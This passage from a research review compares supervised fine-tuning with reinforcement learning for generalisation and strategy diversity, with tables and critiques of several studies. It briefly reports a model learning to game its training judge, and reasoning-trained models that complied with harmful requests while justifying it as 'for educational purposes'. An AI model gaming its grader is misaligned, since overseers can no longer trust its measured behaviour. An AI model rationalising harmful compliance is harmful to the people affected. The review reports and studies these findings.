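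Lee, Kim and colleagues avoid both problems in their strategy counts. They use nearly the same formula, but they have a language model cluster the solutions by strategy, and they use the same number of correct solutions from every model. However, their count leaves out problems a model rarely solves. The 3-billion-parameter comparison included a problem only if each checkpoint solved it in at least 16 of 64 attempts. A strategy that matters only on the hardest problems could therefore disappear without affecting the result.

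### How reliable automatic strategy labels are

Lee, Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge. They instructed it to treat solutions as different if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or view it differently, such as through coordinates instead of classical geometry. To check the judge, they collected two human labels for each of 80 pairs of solutions and settled the disagreements themselves. GPT-5.2 matched the final labels on 85% of pairs, while the human annotators agreed with each other on 80%.

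Those averages combine very different results for clear and borderline cases. The judge matched 62 of the 64 pairs on which the annotators agreed, but only 6 of the 16 on which they didn't. The boundary between strategies is also uncertain in some subjects. Annotators agreed on 91% of algebra pairs but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two judges, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model, a list of 217 strategies drawn from human solutions to 80 competition problems. The models matched new solutions to the list and gave the same label to 85.4% of 924 solutions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.805. In a sample of solutions on which the two models agreed, human coders disagreed with them about 15% of the time (kappa 0.793). Human coders working separately reached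 a kappa of 0.865 with each other.

Labels of this quality can support conclusions about large changes but not small ones. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the 3-billion-parameter model's strategy count fell from 2.30 before GRPO to 1.79 after it. When Lee, Kim and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 instead, the count fell from 2.13 to 1.79. For a model that had also received a reward for varied wording, the count was 1.52 with GPT-5.2 and 1.76 with Claude, so whether it was clearly worse than ordinary GRPO depended on the judge.

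Training a model against a judge makes the judge's labels much less reliable. In another experiment, Lee, Kim and colleagues rewarded the model for solutions that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge placed in different groups. The number of strategies fell 18% during training by the Qwen judge's count, and 38% by the count of GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. The model had learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge counted.

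Variety can be measured without a judge when a task has built-in labels. *DyJR* (2026) first used SFT to teach a model five ways of turning a question into a database query, each beginning with its own prefix. Before RL, the model's 32 attempts at a test question included at least five labels for about 80% of questions. After GRPO, they included only one label for 95% of questions. A program can count prefixes without error, but a prefix does not prove that the model followed the method it names.

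Even perfect labels would cover only the strategies that appear in a model's sampled solutions. Yang and colleagues asked four frontier models for several strategies per problem. The models each produced between 110 and 184 valid strategies, compared with 217 in the human solutions, although they answered at least 95% of the problems correctly when asked for one solution. On a subset of 20 problems, the strongest model found 39 of 55 human strategies after three runs. A strategy missing from a sample may be rare or need a different prompt, so its absence does not prove that the model has lost it.

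### Which measures predict success in new settings

No experiment appears to have ranked these measures by how well they predict success when a familiar strategy fails. The closest evidence concerns new problems of a familiar kind. *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' correct solutions differed on 50 problems and compared this with success on 50 others from the same source. It used text and embedding distances on mathematics, programming and maze problems, and found a positive relationship in five of six comparisons. Part of this relationship may be an artefact, because when a model had too few correct solutions, Li and colleagues filled the set with copies, which lowers the measured variety of weaker models. Stronger models may also be both more accurate and more varied without one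 causing the other.

The evidence for counting correct strategies is better because Lee, Kim and colleagues varied the number of strategies directly. They gave models written plans and compared sets of 16 solutions that covered either one plan or four. The average accuracy of a single solution was the same in both cases, but using four plans instead of one raised pass@16 from 81.7% to 86.2% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 69.3% to 77.0% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

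This does not contradict the formula for pass@k, because p varied with the plan. Suppose a model succeeds half the time with one plan and never with another. If all 16 attempts follow one plan chosen at random, the chance of at least one success is about 50%. If eight attempts follow each plan, the chance is 99.6%. Using several strategies keeps a model from relying entirely on one that fails, so it should also help in new settings.

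The benefit of using different strategies depends on whether the model can carry them out. Lee, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to give three solutions per problem, using either three strategies or one strategy in three formats. Training on different strategies gave an advantage of 11.7 percentage points on problems where the model could carry out the alternatives. On 30 problems where alternatives existed but the model could not carry them out, the advantage was 3.5 points and not statistically significant. Counting only the strategies that lead to correct solutions is therefore a better guide than counting every strategy the model attempts.

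## Evidence that supervised fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

The slogan that SFT memorises while RL generalises dates from January 2025, but experiments suggesting the same thing had appeared in 2023. RL did better in most of the comparisons below, but none tested whether a model had kept a second way of solving a problem.

### Early evidence from human feedback

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) studied RL from human feedback (RLHF), the form of RL then used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, rewards come from a reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer, rather than from an automatic check. The experiments used LLaMA 7B, a Meta base model far weaker than current models.

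In the first task, the model learned to summarise Reddit posts through SFT on about 120,000 posts, followed by RL. The OOD test was to summarise news articles. For the second task, following instructions, Kirk and colleagues used SFT and RLHF models that another group had trained from LLaMA 7B. They tested these on two new sets of instructions. Requests in the harder set combined several linked steps. GPT-4 compared each output with a reference answer, and a model's score was the share of comparisons its outputs won.

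RLHF scored higher than SFT on both familiar and new inputs. Its lead on new inputs does not by itself show better generalisation, because it also led on familiar ones. Kirk and colleagues therefore also measured how much each method's score dropped from familiar to new inputs. The drops were similar for news articles and the easier instructions, and RLHF's was clearly smaller only on the multi-step instructions.

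Two details weaken the summarisation result. In a check with 25 news articles, GPT-4 rated the RLHF summary better than the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time, while human raters preferred each to the reference 30% of the time. The check is too small to overturn the main result, but RLHF's lead on news depends on GPT-4's judgement. Also, generating 16 summaries with the SFT model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest beat RLHF on both Reddit posts and news, without any RL. Some of RLHF's advantage may therefore come from the information in the reward model, which SFT lacks, rather than from RL training itself.

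RLHF also made the summaries much less varied. In a parallel experiment with OPT, another family of Meta models, Kirk and colleagues compared 16 summaries of each post. For the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, a measure of distinct word sequences fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF, and an embedding-based measure fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Strengthening the KL penalty, which should keep a model closer to its more varied SFT starting point, reduced variety further in the LLaMA models. Although these measures do not count strategies, they show that a model can improve on new inputs while its output becomes less varied, so a good OOD score is not evidence that variety was preserved.

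### GeneralPoints and V-IRL

The best-known statement of this claim is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). A later study of models that handle both images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), starts from this gap in generalisation and tries to close it by filtering the SFT data.

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, each with a text-only version and a version with images. In GeneralPoints, the make-24 card game described earlier, the test changes the values of the face cards, and every test hand contains at least one face card. In V-IRL, a navigation task based on real street views, the model follows written directions through a city. During training, it turns by naming a compass direction, such as northwest. In the test, it must choose from "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". The prompt always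 states the card values or the permitted actions, so it contains all the information the model needs.

All runs began with a round of SFT. From that shared checkpoint, some continued with SFT and others switched to PPO, an RL algorithm, with equal compute. The SFT examples had one expert answer per prompt. In RL, a program checked each answer, and the model received feedback on wrong answers and could try again, with up to five attempts in GeneralPoints and two in V-IRL. A GeneralPoints hand counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so these scores are closer to pass@5 with feedback than to pass@1. The V-IRL scores are the share of individual steps that were correct.

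| Test with a changed rule | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Chu and colleagues single out GeneralPoints with images as the case where SFT did not reach a level comparable to RL's under the training rule. They tried a range of learning rates, but none of their SFT runs on this version exceeded 30%. Further SFT also made the model worse at recognising the cards, so the rule was not the only reason it failed.

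The damage from SFT is more striking than the benefit from RL. In GeneralPoints, RL added only 3 to 3.5 percentage points, and the model still failed about 85% of hands under the new rule. In V-IRL with images, the model got 45% of steps right, but completing a route requires getting every step right. At that rate, a ten-step route would succeed about 0.03% of the time if errors were independent. Neither method completed more than 1% of routes.

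RL's gain also depended on the number of attempts. In text-only GeneralPoints, Chu and colleagues varied this number while holding compute constant. RL improved OOD accuracy by 0.5 points with one attempt, 3.0 with five and 6.0 with ten. Part of what RL taught the model may therefore have been how to use feedback, which it could not practise on the single-answer SFT examples. But OOD accuracy still fell when the researchers added wrong attempts and feedback messages to the SFT examples, so a lack of practice with feedback does not explain SFT's decline.

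The researchers also changed the appearance of the tasks but not the rules. With training on black cards, accuracy on red cards fell from 23.6% at the shared checkpoint to 13.7% with SFT, but rose to 41.2% with RL. For navigation, training used routes in New York and the test used 18 routes in nine cities. The score was 16.7% (3 routes) at the shared checkpoint, 11.1% (2 routes) after SFT and 77.8% (14 routes) after RL, so the gain from RL was large but the loss from SFT was only one route.

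Chu and colleagues tried applying RL directly to the original Llama model in text-only GeneralPoints, without SFT, and every run failed. The model wrote long, unstructured replies, in one case a Python program to search for a solution, and the checker could not extract an answer to reward. SFT fixed this by teaching the answer format. RL also could not restore performance when it started from a V-IRL checkpoint that SFT had heavily overfitted, with step accuracy below 1% under the new rule. The experiments therefore compare RL with additional SFT, both after a limited amount of initial SFT.

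### How copied answers can fix a rule in place

For example, a hand might contain an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king. Under the training rule the king is worth 10, and one solution is 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24. The answer must list the cards, then their values, then the formula, so SFT on this example raises the probability that the model writes 10 as the king's value.

The model could learn to do this by looking up the king's value in the prompt, or by associating kings directly with 10 and ignoring the prompt. Because the rule is the same in every training prompt, both methods predict the same token and produce the same loss. Repeated updates can therefore strengthen the direct association until it outweighs the rule in the prompt.

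In the test, the prompt gives the king a value of 13, and a correct solution is (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24. A model that relies on the association writes 10 for the king in the list of values. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the model then uses the 10 in its formula. It may arrive at 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 again, which equals 24, but the checker rejects it because no card in the hand is worth 10.

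The same thing can happen in V-IRL, where the model learns to copy the compass word from the directions into its action. In an example from Chu and colleagues, an overfitted model receives the direction "Turn right to face northwest" and answers with a turn to the northwest, although the prompt no longer permits compass directions. Since every old turning command is invalid under the new rule, this copying would explain why accuracy fell almost to zero.

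Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation by stating a new rule in the prompt but marking answers by the old one. After SFT on GeneralPoints, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68% on this test, close to its 71% on ordinary problems with the training rule. When answers were marked by the new rule, it scored 0%. The model could still do the arithmetic, but it was applying the old rule. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1% under the old rule and about 25% when all face cards were worth 5 or 7. When Lin and colleagues varied the rule in the SFT prompts and included written-out reasoning, SFT scored higher than RL on all but one of their comparisons, so SFT does not necessarily tie a model to one rule.

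"Memorises" is a loose description, because Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, while the failures here come from applying an old rule to new hands. Applying the old rule also doesn't fully explain the difference between SFT and RL, since RL was trained on a single rule too and would have earned full reward by always counting kings as 10. One proposed reason for the difference is that RL trains on the model's own text and so changes its probabilities less.

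The changed rule gives cards new values but does not require a new way of playing, so a model with only one method could still get a perfect score. RL's advantage in GeneralPoints therefore shows that the RL-trained model applied a familiar method more reliably, but does not show that it kept several methods.

Testing whether a model has a second strategy would require blocking its first. For example, four sixes make 24 as 6 × 6 − 6 − 6 or as 6 + 6 + 6 + 6. If the rules prohibited multiplication, a model that always looked for products would fail on this hand, but one that could also look for sums would succeed. Chu and colleagues measured success rates under new values and new appearances, which cannot distinguish these two models.

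### Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems and tested it on other subjects. They trained two SFT models on correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One used solutions written in Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, which produces long reasoning, and the other used solutions written in its ordinary mode. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. The table gives average scores over four tests in each group.

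| | Base model | SFT, thinking mode | SFT, ordinary mode | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

Two of the paper's averages for other-reasoning tasks do not match the individual scores (the paper gives RL's as 60.0), so the table uses averages recalculated from those scores.

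SFT on mathematics improved average performance on other reasoning by about 14 or 15 points, but the effect varied by subject. Most of the gain came from a planning test, where accuracy rose from 10.7% to about 69% with either kind of SFT, slightly above RL's 65.4%. In programming, SFT lowered accuracy from 29.7% to 21.9% or 23.5%, depending on the kind of SFT, while RL raised it to 40.6%.

SFT and RL differed most clearly on tasks that need little reasoning, which mainly measure retention. Instruction-following accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.3% after SFT in thinking mode, but was 70.0% after RL. The same SFT model's score on a test of spotting fabricated content fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Random guessing between "factual" and "fabricated" would score about 50%, so 2.3% suggests that the model often did not answer in a form the grader accepted.

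An example from Huan and colleagues supports this reading. When they asked the SFT model for a resignation email, it filled its reply with words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were working through a mathematics problem. As in GeneralPoints, the model carried over something that all its training examples shared, in this case long deliberation. Its low scores may therefore overstate how much ability it lost. They may also reflect a short training run of one and a half passes through the data. Ren and colleagues found that instruction-following in the same base model recovered with longer SFT.

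RL also changed the model's probabilities less than SFT did. On instruction-following prompts, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT in ordinary mode. This fits with RL's better retention, but the comparison is confounded because the SFT models learned from another model's text, while the RL model learned from its own. SFT on the base model's own correct solutions would have helped to show whether the method or the source of the text caused the difference.

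Huan and colleagues also surveyed more than 20 open models trained for reasoning. They calculated a transferability index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models in their detailed comparison had a negative index, while five of six RL models had a positive one. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8, close to the −6.7 of the SFT model LIMO-32B.

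This pattern is hard to interpret because the starting models differed. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, which had more instruction-following ability to lose, whereas all six RL models started from base models. One SFT model and one RL model both started from Qwen3-14B-Base, so this difference doesn't affect their comparison. Their indices were −56.6 for SFT and +38.9 for RL, which supports the claim that RL retains more.

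The sign of the index is more informative than its size, because a small gain in mathematics inflates the index. In the controlled experiment, SFT in ordinary mode had an index of +741.5 for other reasoning, compared with +79.6 for RL, even though RL had the higher average score there.

### New combinations of known parts

Fu and Liu (2026) tested whether models can combine familiar words and rules in new ways. Their four benchmarks involve translating commands into actions, sentences into logical notation, and questions into database queries. They compared SFT with SFT followed by GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With a simple right-or-wrong reward, the models trained with GRPO were more accurate in all eight test settings, by 0.3 to 6.6 points, though the extra training may account for some of this difference. The largest gain was on commands that required longer outputs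 than those in training, but accuracy there stayed below 25%.

Fu and Liu also looked for signs of memorisation in the models' wrong answers. On two benchmarks, they extracted every three-token sequence from these answers, removed those that also occurred in the correct answer, and checked how common the rest were in the training data. The SFT models' wrong answers contained more sequences that were common in the training data. This is more direct evidence of memorisation than a low accuracy score, because it suggests SFT models tend to fall back on common fragments of their training data when they fail.

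RL's advantage largely disappeared when the models had ten attempts.

| | SFT, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@1 | SFT, pass@10 | GRPO, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer commands | 11.0% | 18.6% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| New forms of database query | 77.9% | 81.6% | 83.3% | 83.4% |

Within ten attempts, the SFT models could already produce nearly all the correct answers that the GRPO models found. GRPO mainly made those answers more likely on the first attempt. Each problem has only one accepted output, so the equal pass@10 scores don't measure whether either model could reach it in more than one way.

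## How the number and variety of demonstrations change the comparison

The SFT runs cited for the slogan "SFT memorises, RL generalises" used narrow data or short schedules. Chu and colleagues gave the model one expert answer per prompt and kept the rule fixed, and Huan and colleagues trained for only one and a half passes through their data. Later researchers kept the ordinary SFT loss but changed the demonstrations or the length of training. In several of their experiments SFT matched RL, although the best demonstrations often came from a model that had already been trained with RL.

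### Varied prompts and written-out reasoning

Lin and colleagues, who found that SFT models applied an old rule to new GeneralPoints hands, also tried to remove the cause of this error. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GeneralPoints and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The Sokoban training puzzles had a 6 × 6 grid, one box and the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test puzzles had renamed commands, a larger grid or a second box.

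The researchers varied the prompts in the demonstrations and replaced bare answers with written-out reasoning. In Sokoban, they gave each example four random words as commands and stated what each word meant. In GeneralPoints, they gave the face cards several different values. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Sokoban, training conditions | Commands renamed as symbols | 10 × 10 grid, two boxes | GeneralPoints, face cards worth 11 to 13 | GeneralPoints, five cards |
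|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, written reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, both changes | 100% | 100% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| RL | 90% | 55% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts nearly solved the renaming problem, because a model could no longer reach a low loss while ignoring the stated commands. They did little for harder puzzles. In GeneralPoints, they raised accuracy from 23% to 71% when face cards were worth 5, but left it at 7% when the values were larger than any in training. Written reasoning helped most with those larger values and with harder puzzles.

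The comparison with RL is less even than it looks in the table. Lin and colleagues took the written reasoning from Qwen3-8B models that they had first trained with RL on each task, and kept only correct solutions, so SFT on that reasoning depended on an earlier RL run. The RL baseline was also weak in places. The Llama model solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, compared with 99% after SFT with both changes. The paper reports no separate RL run with varied prompts. With written reasoning alone, the Qwen model did much worse after SFT than after RL when it had to use symbols as commands, but the Llama model did better after SFT on all three sets of renamed commands. The researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by an average that included the OOD tests, which can hide a later decline. Answer-only SFT typically improved briefly on renamed commands before collapsing.

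The tests concern reading instructions and carrying out longer calculations, so they don't show whether either method kept a second strategy.

### Longer training and better solutions

Ren and colleagues argue that some reported failures of SFT came from stopping too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one correct, long-reasoning solution from Qwen3-32B. One pass through the data took 80 updates, and the full run took 640. The table shows averages over three training runs.

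| | Base model | 20 updates | 80 updates | 640 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| Programming | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| Instruction-following | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |
| Average tokens per reply, instruction-following | 3,700 | 28,300 | 8,900 | 3,800 |

Accuracy fell sharply within the first pass, then recovered. Much of the fall came from the length of the replies. At 20 updates they averaged 28,300 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so many must have been cut off before reaching an answer. Ren and colleagues describe early models that had learned to write at length but kept exploring unproductive paths. Later models wrote less and checked their work more.

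Recovery takes longer at a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller. At one-fifth the rate, instruction-following accuracy was still only 41.6% after two passes, close to the score Huan and colleagues measured after their short run on the same base model. However, training for sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate eventually lowered scores on most tests, including mathematics.

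The choice of solutions mattered as much as the schedule. Ren and colleagues compared four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. Three paired the same mathematics problems with different solutions: Qwen3-32B's full reasoning, only its final step-by-step solutions, and human-written solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection in which some solutions skip steps. The fourth used full reasoning on Countdown, the toy arithmetic game. These are the final scores for Qwen3-14B-Base.

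| SFT data | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming | Graduate-level science | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Full reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Final solutions only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Full reasoning on Countdown | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

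The effect of SFT on mathematics depended on the solutions in the training data. The NuminaMath solutions lowered scores on mathematics and the other tasks, while Qwen3-32B's solutions to the same problems improved all four scores. Countdown examples contain almost no mathematical knowledge, so the benefits of training on them probably came from general reasoning habits. However, full reasoning supplies many more tokens per example than a final solution, so some of its advantage may come from the greater amount of training text.

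Weaker models gained much less. With full reasoning and the same schedule, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 showed small gains or losses, while the 14-billion version improved broadly. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. InternLM2.5-20B-Base is larger than Qwen3-14B-Base, but it scored lower before SFT, and Countdown training raised its MATH-500 accuracy only from 53.7% to 54.5%.

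Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. The SFT model did better than the GRPO model on all five reasoning tests, and results elsewhere were mixed. But the SFT model learned from a larger model's written solutions, while the GRPO model learned only from its own attempts and their rewards, and the two runs used different amounts of compute.

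SFT on full reasoning also made the models less safe. The researchers gave three models 300 harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 judged the replies. Full compliance rose substantially in all three after SFT on full reasoning, and much less after SFT on final solutions to the same problems. In one pattern, the reply began with a warning, justified answering as "for educational purposes" and then gave harmful details. A rule-based detector found such self-justification in 6.3% of the Qwen3-14B base model's replies, 31.0% after SFT on final solutions and 67.3% after SFT on full reasoning. The detector counts key phrases, so it is more likely to find them in longer reasoning. But the rise in compliance doesn't depend on the detector, and it shows that better OOD reasoning can come with a loss of safety that reasoning tests don't measure.

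### One correct answer or many rollouts

In a typical comparison, the model trains on several of its own attempts at each problem in RL, but on only one demonstration per problem in SFT. Hou and colleagues tested how much of RL's advantage comes from this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,400 mathematics problems, using eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. The model's average score on twelve tests outside mathematics rose from 33.8 to 43.8.

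The solutions used for SFT came from two models, the stronger Qwen3-14B and the Qwen2.5-7B model that had just been trained with RL. The second had been trained from the base model, so its text was closer to what the base model would write. With one correct solution per problem, SFT on either set of solutions roughly matched RL in mathematics but scored lower on the other tests.

The researchers then kept only the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL. This gave better general reasoning than using a larger set that included problems it had never solved. Next, they gave SFT as many correct solutions per problem as RL had produced, about 39,000 in all, which brought SFT close to RL. Finally, they added about 98,000 wrong solutions, for a total of 138,000, to match all the rollouts used in RL. The table gives average scores outside mathematics.

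| Source of SFT solutions | One correct solution per problem | 138,000 solutions, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model only | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| 70% RL-trained, 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | below 44.4 |
| 50% of each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% RL-trained, 90% Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-14B only | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The best mixture scored 0.6 points above RL. That gap is about one standard error of the difference if the errors are independent, and the researchers did not repeat the training with other random seeds, so the result supports a tie rather than a win for SFT. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture, half and half, also tied with RL (42.6 against 42.5).

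Training on wrong solutions helped, possibly because they still taught useful steps. Two language models judged the intermediate reasoning entirely or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of a sample of these solutions. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones, the score barely changed, from 43.7 to 43.4. They replaced only a tenth of the wrong solutions, so this is a limited test.

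More computation alone didn't explain the gain, because scores outside mathematics fell when Hou and colleagues held compute constant and repeated a smaller set of solutions. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, found that eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000. The amount of training may explain the difference. Each of Ren and colleagues' models processed only about 20,000 long solutions, counting repeats, and models seem to need repetition before they can use such solutions well. Each model in Hou and colleagues' fixed-compute comparison processed more than 100,000, so it may have had less to gain from repetition.

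The main weakness in the case for SFT is that it tied with RL only when much of its data came from the RL-trained model, so it was partly copying the results of RL. With 138,000 solutions from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT scored 36.7, 7.1 points below RL. On Qwen3-8B-Base the corresponding gap was 2.8 points. These experiments show that the SFT loss can transfer what a model learned through RL, but not that SFT can replace RL when no RL-trained model is available.

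Answer-format failures also complicate the comparison. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. With one solution per problem, the model trained with SFT on Qwen3-14B's data scored 1.1%, and the base model scored 9.2%. The SFT model's score is so far below chance that the grader probably failed to recognise most of its answers.

This problem accounts for much of RL's lead. Without MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+, RL's advantage falls from 3.7 points to 0.25 over the 70/30 mixture, and from 8.9 points to 3.0 over SFT on Qwen3-14B's data. The same problem affects the evidence that more data helps. Going from one solution per problem to 138,000 solutions in total added 5.0 points to the average when the RL-trained model supplied them. Raising the scores on the two MMLU tests to RL's level would alone add 3.7 points. Hou and colleagues give only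 averages for the larger datasets, so it is unclear whether the extra solutions taught better reasoning, a more readable answer format or both.

### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues propose that more solutions help because they include more rare methods. They used Qwen3-32B to label the methods in each solution, which produced a list of 138 methods, a few very common and many rare. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times in a dataset. When the solutions came from the RL-trained model, a dataset with one solution per problem covered 101 methods, and a dataset with eight per problem covered 132.

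Part of this increase follows from how coverage is defined. A method found in 0.2% of solutions would appear about 30 times among 15,000 solutions and 240 times among 120,000. It would count as covered only in the larger set, although it was no more common there. Extra solutions can still add variety for an individual problem, because one solution usually shows a single approach while eight may show several.

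Models trained on more solutions also used rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. To test for a causal effect, the researchers trained one model only on solutions that used more common methods, and compared it with a model also trained on solutions that used rare ones.

| | Without rare methods in training | With rare methods in training |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of rare methods, MMLU-Pro | 455 | 550 |
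| Of these, in correct answers | 40 | 108 |
| Uses of rare methods, MMLU-Pro+ | 431 | 589 |
| Of these, in correct answers | 21 | 84 |

The increase in the use of rare methods, 21% on one test and 37% on the other, supports the idea that demonstrations of them carry over to new subjects. The larger increase in correct answers is harder to interpret, because SFT models often seemed to fail on answer format in these two tests. If one model gave more answers in a readable format, its rare methods would appear in more correct answers too.

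Many of the 138 labels, such as percentages, unit conversion and arithmetic operations, are also closer to topics or basic tools than to strategies. A model can use many of them across a test while solving each problem in only one way. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the range of techniques a model applies to new subjects than of whether it can still solve a given problem in more than one way.

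### A theorem about frequent and rare methods

Hou and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about a very small model with one attention layer, the part of a language model that sets how much weight each token in the prompt gets. Each of L questions has K correct answers, one for each solution method. Each method has its own cue, a token in the prompt that points to it. Training prompts contain the cues for all K methods, mixed with filler tokens, so any of the K answers is correct. An OOD prompt contains the cue for only one method, and only the matching answer is correct. The model already links each cue to its answer, and training changes only how much weight it gives each token.

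Let pₖ be the share of a question's SFT demonstrations that use method k. The theorem assumes that one method keeps a substantial share while every other method's share shrinks towards zero as K grows. For large K, it states:

- After RL, the error on any mixture of OOD prompts is at most of order 1/K³.
- After SFT, the error is also at most of order 1/K³ if the test needs only methods with pₖ ≥ 1/log K.
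- After SFT, accuracy is at most 1/2 if the test needs only methods with pₖ ≤ 1/K.

Under the theorem, SFT generalises only to methods that are frequent enough in its data, while RL generalises to all of them. If K were 1,000, the two thresholds would be about 14% and 0.1%, and the theorem does not cover the range between them. Since the methods' shares of the data add up to one, at most six could reach the higher threshold. So even if its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show that more demonstrations would let SFT match RL on every method.

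RL's success on all methods depends on a symmetric starting point. In the paper's derivation, the RL update to the attention on method k's cue is proportional to the average over prompts of

Sₖ × [(1 − Φ)(Fₖ − m) + c]

Here Sₖ is the attention the model already gives to the cue, Fₖ is the probability of the matching answer, and Φ is the total probability of all correct answers. The terms m and c are the same for every method, and c is positive. Because training starts with all attention parameters at zero, Sₖ and Fₖ are almost identical across methods, and each method gets almost the same update. The analysis covers only that one update.

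If one method starts with more attention and a higher probability than another, the same formula gives the favoured method a larger update, and RL widens the gap. Base models start with such preferences. The theorem's balanced result therefore depends on an assumption that base models don't meet, so it is poor evidence that RL preserves rare methods in practice.

The proof that SFT fails on rare methods also appears to contain an error. It assumes that, after SFT, the model divides its attention equally between a rare cue and the filler. But an earlier lemma in the paper implies that SFT shifts attention away from filler, leaving a filler token with at most about 1/K² as much weight as a rare cue. The model would then attend almost entirely to the cue and answer correctly, so the claim that SFT fails on rare methods has to rest on the experiments.

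### The effect of hard examples

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* attributes RL's advantage to the difficulty of the examples it learns from. GRPO gets no learning signal from a problem when the model's attempts all succeed or all fail, so it learns only from problems of medium difficulty. SFT learns from every example, including those the model never gets right.

The researchers tested this idea on Qwen2.5-VL models, which take images as well as text. After a short initial round of SFT, the model answered each training question eight times. They called a question easy if all eight answers were correct, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT separately on each group, using equal numbers of examples. In one task, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to name objects in photographs, and the OOD test used paintings and other artistic images of the objects. Accuracy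 on the artistic images was 57.3% before this training. It rose to 59.4% with easy examples and 58.7% with medium ones, but fell to 43.3% with hard ones. On ordinary photographs, hard examples improved accuracy about as much as medium ones did, so an in-distribution test would not have revealed this drop.

In a longer comparison, the researchers averaged four OOD tests, two on naming objects and two on locating them from a description.

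| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on all examples | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| GRPO on all examples | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4% | 61.1% |

The last figure is recalculated from the four individual scores, because the paper's average of 62.1% does not match them. In the smaller model, GRPO still did best on both tests of locating objects, so filtering did not help equally on every task.

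Easy examples give GRPO no signal, yet adding them to the medium ones improved SFT's average. The important difference therefore seems to be that RL avoids hard examples, not that it concentrates on medium ones. Hard examples made up 13.5% of the full training set for object naming but produced larger updates than the others. Adding 5% of the hard examples to the filtered data lowered accuracy on artistic images by 3.7 points.

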